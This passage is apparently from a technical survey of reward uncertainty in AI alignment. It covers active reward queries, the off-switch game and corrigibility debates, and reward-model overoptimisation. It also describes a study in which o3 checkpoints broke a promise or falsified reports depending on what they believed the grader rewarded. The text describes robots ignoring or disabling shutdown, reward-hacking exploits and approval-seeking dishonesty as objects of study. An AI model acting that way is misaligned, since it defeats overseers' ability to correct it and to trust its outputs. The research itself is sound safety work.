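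A strict worst-case planner would assign no value to any of these answers, because the detour it takes already earns 1, the most a robot could earn even if it knew C was true. The worst-case rule can therefore keep a robot on the detour forever, even when one question would let it take the shortcut safely.

If the person answers "Is it C?" wrongly 10 percent of the time, the question's value falls from 2.1 to 1.2. Above an error rate of 37 percent, the question has no value because the robot would take the shortcut whatever the answer. The effort of asking also reduces the question's value, but the robot can use one answer on every later trip.

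### Questions that reduce regret

Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret to choose questions as well as policies. Their "bound queries" ask a person whether the reward for some action in some state is at least b, which the person can answer by comparing that outcome with a gamble. If the best possible reward is 10 and the worst is −10, a coin toss between them is worth 0, so anyone who prefers the outcome to the coin toss gives it a reward of at least 0. Each query sets b to the midpoint of the current bounds, so each answer halves the gap between them.

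They compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest gap. The other multiplies each gap by how often the current minimax-regret policy, or the adversary's rival policy, visits the corresponding state and action, then picks the largest product. Under the second rule, a gap of 10 at a state and action visited 0.1 times scores 1, while a gap of 3 at one visited twice scores 6.

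The test used 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, and a program answered the questions using true rewards hidden from the system. With the weighted rule, maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, but the system needed the other answers to prove it. At the end, the gaps still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. The widest-gap rule left only 15.6 percent, but regret fell more slowly because many of its questions were about rewards that hardly affected the choice of policy.

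On the server problem, which has 900 rewards, the weighted rule brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 percent of the rewards. With worst-case planning and the same rule, the questions covered 68 percent of the rewards and regret fell more slowly.

The simulated answers were always correct, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work.

### Questions that provide the most information

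A posterior can accommodate wrong answers, and the usual way to choose questions for it is by information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over R of H(answer | R).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. The difference separates the two possible reasons for a 50 percent prediction. If the two responses are equally good, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the posterior is split evenly between opposite four-point leads, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is only 0.13 bits, so the gain is 0.87 bits.

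*Active Inverse Reward Design* applies this criterion to choices between proxy rewards. In its main example, Alice designs a reward for a program that buys her flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight is the best one available. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. With one, the program would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her first choice, but by picking the second reward she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

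Small sets of options also make the inference easier, because the normalising constant Z(R) covers only the proxies in the set. The researchers used simulated answers to test the method on choosing flights and on moving around a grid of attractive and unattractive objects. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions by information gain lowered regret further. Large sets did better on the first question, when the system still has to find out which behaviour is best.

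The method has only one training environment, so it cannot learn the weight of anything missing from that environment. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects environments it meets in use, and a person answers the same question separately for each one. In his simulations, the single-environment method came close to the best policy after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches, or after about 40 when each batch introduced new features. Asking for one answer to cover a whole batch failed because the posterior never converged on a reward.

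Liampas chose the questions by information gain and used risk aversion only to plan routes. While the reward was still uncertain, the cautious planner earned much less than one that maximised average reward, and in some maps its robot stayed near the start. This loss almost disappeared once the robot had learned the reward. This caution is easier to justify while answers are still coming in than permanently.

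### Choosing the form of the question

People can also correct a robot as it moves, approve or reject single actions, or demonstrate a safe one. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose where to ask for feedback and which kind to request. The robot knows its task but not which side effects, such as breaking a vase, people mind.

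The robot groups similar situations and asks for feedback more often in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks a form of feedback by weighing how likely the person is to provide it, how much effort it takes and how well the robot learned from earlier feedback of that form. A bonus for rarely received forms keeps the robot from settling on one too early.

In four simulated tasks, this approach led to side effects no more severe than those of the alternatives. In a city navigation task, avoiding side effects raised the average cost of reaching the goal to 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored them and 51 for one that knew all the penalties. When feedback was limited, the robot learned most from corrections, but these required constant supervision. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in the vase task. Anand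 and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback a person gives is immediate and accurate.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Training a language model can involve more than 100,000 comparisons between responses, too many to show to people as they arise. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send the comparisons their reward model is uncertain about to a slower but more accurate AI judge. The reward model reads two responses together and estimates how much better one is than the other, so differences in overall score level aren't mistaken for uncertainty. It also estimates how far the pair lies from its 6,766 training comparisons, using a formula similar to that of a Bayesian last layer. Pairs beyond a set distance go to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reward model still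 judges pairs that are close in quality but within that distance, since a better judge could add little.

The table shows accuracy on two standard tests when the judge received the most uncertain pairs or the same number of random ones.

| Test and share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs | Time for uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, none | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
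| RewardBench, 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench, all | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench, none | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench, 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench, all | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5 percent of the pairs to the judge achieved 86 percent of the possible improvement in 55 percent of the time. On RM-Bench, which is harder, sending 44.1 percent of the pairs achieved only 69 percent of the possible improvement. Uncertain pairs take the judge longer than random ones, so the time falls by less than the number of calls does.

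The effect on a trained language model was small. On Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult requests, the model won 28.1 percent of comparisons after training with the reward model alone, 29.8 percent when the judge decided 18.3 percent of the pairs, and 28.5 percent when the judge decided a similar number of randomly chosen pairs. One of the runs with random pairs scored 26.5 percent, lower than training without a judge, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

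Xu and colleagues used each verdict only for the current training step. They suggest adding the judged pairs to the reward model's training data and sending the most uncertain ones to human annotators, but they tested neither idea. An AI judge can also be wrong about what people want, in which case it would need to pass the question to a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge needs well-calibrated uncertainty to do this, and that language models' reports of their own uncertainty are unreliable.

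### The off-switch game

In the limiting case, the system proposes an action and lets a person veto it, without asking about the reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this case to study whether a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. Acting is worth U to the person, and being off is worth 0. The robot wants to maximise the person's return but doesn't know U. A rational person who does know U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Without waiting, the robot can get only the better of the average U and 0. The incentive to wait is therefore

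E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0.

It is strictly positive if U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a person can switch off the robot's plan to take the shortcut, in which case it takes the detour. Relative to the detour, the shortcut is worth +9 under A, +5 under B and −21 under C, an average of 4.8. If the robot waits for the person's decision, the person blocks the shortcut only under C, and the average rises to 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.9. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore 2.1, the same as the value of asking "Is it C?", because the person's decision reveals the answer.

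A robot that is certain of the reward gains nothing from waiting, but designers can't just make it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the person errs

The incentive can disappear if people make mistakes. Suppose the person in the example makes the wrong decision with probability e under every hypothesis. Waiting is then worth 6.9 − 9e, so the robot does better to ignore the switch when the error rate is above 23 percent. Asking a question remains useful up to 37 percent because, unlike a veto, it lets the robot respond to a doubtful "yes" by taking the mixed route.

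*The Off-Switch Game* also gives a formula for people who err less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction).

The slope is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more incentive to leave the off switch alone when it is more uncertain, and less when the person's decisions are less discerning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a robot that learns from a person's imperfect choices in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, and likewise found that the robot must be uncertain about her preferences to have a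 reason to leave the switch alone.

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with a program for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

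| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should approve only on version 2, for an average of 1. If it runs old programs without asking and waits only with new ones, the average is 1.75. If it told her which program it has, she could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a rational person who knows everything it knows. But giving the person more information, though not all of it, can make the assistant defer less.

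### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot's incentive to let people switch it off fails when its model of the reward is faulty, which is when people most need the off switch. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programming error changes the minus to a plus. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2, so it ignores every instruction to stop, and half the time the person loses 50. This 5 percent risk subtracts 2.5 from the robot's average value. The other cases can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

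If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But a faulty robot may avoid situations where anyone could give that command. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a reward that gives the robot no reason to avoid or damage the module.

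*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the main argument against simply programming obedience. They prove that blind obedience is optimal only if the person never errs. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model does better by inferring what the person wants from all their orders and sometimes disobeying one. They accept that the model will often be wrong, and propose making the robot err towards obedience. In their simulations, a robot obeyed too little when its model lacked features that people cared about, and more than necessary when the model had irrelevant extra features. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many. The robot can also check its model by obeying for a while and testing how well the model predicts the person's orders.

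Carey replies that this check fails if the robot can't distinguish two actions. It would count every order as correctly predicted and then carry out the wrong action. The two positions are compatible in practice, because uncertainty gives a robot with a roughly correct model a reason to accept correction, but a separate override is still necessary since nobody can guarantee that the model is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this among the conditions that deference depends on.

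### Tired people and unforeseen situations

The results on choosing questions come from simulated answers, except for the language-model tests and an Atari task in which Anand and Saisubramanian used recordings of human players. Real people contradict themselves, and a long session may make them more careless. Asking fewer questions and repeating the important ones helps when people make careless mistakes, but not when they have never thought about the matter.

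A question can also address only a possibility that the designers or the system have considered. Suppose the robot's posterior contained A and B but not C. The shortcut is best under both A and B, so the robot would calculate that asking about the unfamiliar ground had no value, and it would take the shortcut without asking. Liampas's robot can learn about new features because its designers gave it a way to register them. Without such a mechanism, neither a question nor a veto helps until somebody notices the damage.

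## Testing whether the hedging works

If a robot's posterior leaves out hypothesis C, the robot can't detect the omission from its own estimates, so someone has to test the finished policy against evidence that wasn't used to train it.

### Five measures

The usual test scores a policy under a gold reward not used in training. A hedge helps only when something goes wrong. If we draw the gold reward from the original posterior over A, B and C, the shortcut beats the mixed route nine times in ten, so a test with a single gold reward will usually make hedging look worse than not hedging.

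For language models, the gold reward is itself a model and may share the proxy's mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* evaluated the same policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and with a general language model not trained on them. The general language model detected more overoptimisation.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the chance of doing worse than the reference policy, but this does not reflect the size of the loss. With the detour as the reference, the shortcut and the mixed route both have a 10 percent chance of doing worse, but the shortcut would lose 21 points and the mixed route 7. Evaluations should include the average size of the loss alongside its probability.

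A designer can also keep some reward hypotheses out of training and score the policy under them to check whether it does well only under the hypotheses it trained on. However, held-out hypotheses usually come from the same evidence and assumptions as the others, so if C is missing from one group, it is probably missing from both.

Tests in changed environments, such as the Lavaland maps with lava, can expose parts of the reward that made no difference in training, but they cover only the changes somebody thought of. A low score may also mean that the policy generalizes poorly to the new environment, so the designer needs to compare it with a policy trained in that environment on the gold reward.

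The last measure is the average return given up, which is 1 point a trip for the mixed route and 4.8 for the detour. These figures depend on the posterior, so they are wrong if the posterior is wrong.

### When the true reward is not on the list

The probabilities in a posterior add up to one even if every hypothesis is false. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose owner pushes it down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. None of the arm's hypotheses includes distance from the table, so it treats her pushes as evidence about something else.

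Most methods assume the person has a fixed level of skill, like the α in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Bobu and colleagues call this level β (unrelated to the KL penalty) and infer it together with the hypothesis. They treat a low β under every hypothesis as a sign that the list of hypotheses is incomplete.

Suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses, that a person likes smooth movement (a weight of +1) or dislikes it (a weight of −1). It shows her 20 pairs of runs in which one run is three units smoother, and she picks the smoother one 13 times. She actually cares only about her flower bed, and the smoother runs happened to stay further from it slightly more often. With β fixed at 1, each choice multiplies or divides the odds that she likes smoothness by e³, so the six extra choices for smoothness bring those odds to 66 million to one.

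But someone who liked smoothness that much would have picked the smoother run 95 percent of the time, not 65 percent. The β that best fits her answers is about 0.2, which reduces the odds to 41 to 1.

A low β can mean that a person has a concern missing from the hypotheses, or that she is answering carelessly. Repeating the questions helps distinguish the two, because only a careless person will contradict herself. A harder problem, which Bobu and colleagues point out, is that more flexible hypotheses can more easily explain any single correction, so it takes a lot of varied input to show that none of them explains every correction. Neural reward models are very flexible, so a low β is least useful as a warning for them.

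The robot may also be wrong about what the person could have done. Someone who takes the less muddy of two paths will seem to like mud if the robot believes a dry path was open to her. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the worst case, such a mistake moves the robot's belief directly away from the true reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, the reward error consistently shrank as the model came closer to how people behaved.

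### When the reward models share a mistake

*Helping or Herding?* trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes to test how far reward models make the same mistakes. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. The paper then fine-tuned every model five times for each task, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful dialogue and writing summaries that stay true to their source.

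On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on the Reddit task, accuracy averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different responses more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the model that picked rated its choices more highly than models from other runs did, so they shared some of its errors.

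The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. With best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, the chosen summaries beat the starting model's 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90 percent with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning pushed the policies further from the starting model, and the judge's score sometimes fell while the proxy rose. This was most common with single reward models, and with ensembles from five pretraining runs it happened only for the smallest reward models.

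Five exploits persisted even with those ensembles. In dialogue, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to about 50 percent. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors.

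Ensembles measure uncertainty well near the cases they trained on but tend to underestimate it far from them. Suppose five reward models have all learned from short answers that longer is better, at 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points per 100 extra words. An answer padded with 1,000 extra words gets scores between 9 and 11. The minimum rule gives it 9, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives it 9.75, even if the padding is worthless.

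Simple statistics can reveal this exploit, although disagreement between the models won't. Developers can track the length, format and copying of responses during training, and ask people to judge a sample when any of these leaves the range found in the preference data.

### When a few scores are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail to limit the damage from reward errors when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy. A tail is heavy if the chance that the reward exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

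The proof works by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t. These responses then contribute at least c points to the average score, however high t is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when c = 10.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence if the original chance was exp(−t) | KL divergence if it was exp(−√t), a heavy tail |
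|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.03 |

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points, or any other number, with almost no divergence from the reference policy by producing rarer and more extreme responses. If the true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence barely changes it, so a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and be no better than the reference policy.

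The theorem requires the average proxy reward under the reference policy to be finite, and the score to depend only on the finished text. It proves that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow. They think the bad outcome is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value.

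They also proved that if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This result requires independence. Suppose a reward model errs only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and its errors are large but average zero. The top scores then go mostly to middling responses with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the top-scoring responses levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. (The paper gives this limit as zero, but it is one for the normal distributions the paper specifies.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on the true reward.

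Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the language model they tested, and would gain less than 0.03 points. They therefore suspect that the overoptimisation seen so far comes from errors that depend on the true reward.

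A bounded reward prevents the problem, but it can create another when the true reward has a heavy tail. A trading program with capped rewards receives the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one. Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward bounded for a broad class of heavy tails. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of C(π), the coverage measure from Huang and colleagues. For the heavy tail in the table, it rises from 22 to 298 as the threshold increases, while the KL divergence falls.

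### When caution goes too far

A designer can detect excessive caution by comparing the gains and losses from each step toward caution. Moving from the shortcut to the mixed route lowers the average return by 1 point and raises CVaR over the worst 20 percent by 6. Moving on to the detour lowers the average by another 3.8 points and raises CVaR by only 2. Tests should also include something unfamiliar but good.

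*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* shows how one measure can hide this problem. Its method, UARD, keeps five estimates of each action's long-term value and collects reward ratings from three annotators. Let μ be the mean of the five values, σ_m their standard deviation, and σ_h the standard deviation of the ratings. With the paper's settings, the agent normally picks the action with the highest

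μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h).

An action worth 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, scores 4. An action worth 6, with both standard deviations at 0.1, scores 5, so the agent prefers it. When values are negative, uncertainty raises the score instead. If the two actions are worth −10 and −6, they score −4 and −5, so the agent picks the first, which is both worse and less certain. The paper proves that uncertainty lowers an action's score only for positive values.

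The main experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Three traps each gave 4 points under the proxy but were harmful under the true reward. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, while UARD visited them 274 times, or 93.6 percent fewer. The agent had to act on the uncertainty to avoid the traps. In a component test, agents that measured both kinds of uncertainty but didn't discount for it visited traps 13.5 times, while an ordinary agent visited them 16.2 times and UARD almost never did.

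An agent that never left its starting corner would avoid every trap, so a drop in trap visits doesn't by itself show that the hedging works. UARD's average reward was 1.23, while a direct run to the goal takes 18 steps and earns about 8, so UARD probably seldom reached the goal. The paper attributes the low reward to avoiding traps.

The paper's figures for a 6 × 6 grid are contradictory. It reports a true return of −4.0 for UARD and a proxy return of 9.1, a difference of 13.1, but lists the gap as 3.2. The true return is what 40 steps without reaching the goal would give, while the proxy return is about what a direct run to the goal would earn. An agent that almost never enters a trap should have nearly equal returns under both rewards.

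### When error and uncertainty come apart

UARD assumes that the error in the reward grows with the measured uncertainty, and its simulation is set up to make this true. Three simulated annotators each report the reward plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first annotator and 0.3 for the second. For the third, it is 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The typical disagreement is about 0.6 at a trap and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement between the ratings shows where the traps are.

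Real annotators might all like confident answers and so agree on a score that is too high. They might also disagree about useful behaviour, which the formula would then discourage. The five value estimates converge as the agent gains experience, so if it visits a trap often enough, they will agree on the trap's value under the proxy, even though the proxy is wrong.

Training makes the problem worse by searching for actions with high scores and low uncertainty, so even a few exceptions to the assumption can determine what the policy does.

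The paper also tested UARD with up to 30 percent random noise in the ratings. At 30 percent, UARD averaged 0.4 safety violations, compared with 23.4 for standard methods. But random noise makes annotators disagree, which UARD can detect. A harder test would move the third annotator's extra noise from the traps to the goal. The formula would then discount the goal and leave the traps attractive.

### What the model learns to pursue

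Hedging changes the scores that a model receives in training, but a model could earn high scores because it pursues what people want or because it pursues its grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

A capable model may recognise a test if the prompt states the grader's preference, so the researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In the documents for one copy of a model, the grader rewards one behaviour while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The researchers reversed the two preferences for a second copy. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows which party has more influence. The documents have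 to cover both parties because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies its method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the work. The paper reports the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

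| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed about the grader. The researchers found the same pattern in a task about falsifying reports. They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

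To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known aims. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards raised the grader's influence on one coding choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. They also trained one model to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one to please users. The method correctly identified the aims of the first two, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

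None of these experiments used a hedged reward, so they don't show whether hedging makes reward-seeking more or less likely. But the lowest score from an ensemble is still a grader's score. A model that seeks approval will get the same reward as one that pursues what people want whenever the two behave alike, and correcting bad behaviour may only teach the approval-seeking model what the grader checks. That model could also do well under a gold reward if it can work out what the test measures. Developers therefore need to test whether good behaviour persists when the model's beliefs about the grader change.

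### Failures, symptoms and remedies

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward is not among the hypotheses | People answer consistently, but no hypothesis explains their answers well | Add features and ask about the unexplained choices |
| Reward models share an error | Length, format or content drifts while the models still agree | Vary the pretraining and have people judge the new kinds of response |
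| Reward errors have a heavy tail | A few responses account for most of the rise in the average score | Bound the reward or penalise rare responses more heavily |
| The policy is too cautious | The average return falls with little improvement in the worst cases | Weaken the penalty or ask people about the avoided behaviour |
| Error does not grow with measured uncertainty | People reject behaviour that scored well with low uncertainty | Compare errors with uncertainty on the trained policy's own behaviour |
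| The model pursues the grader's approval | Its behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader | Test checkpoints throughout training, since retraining may only hide the problem |
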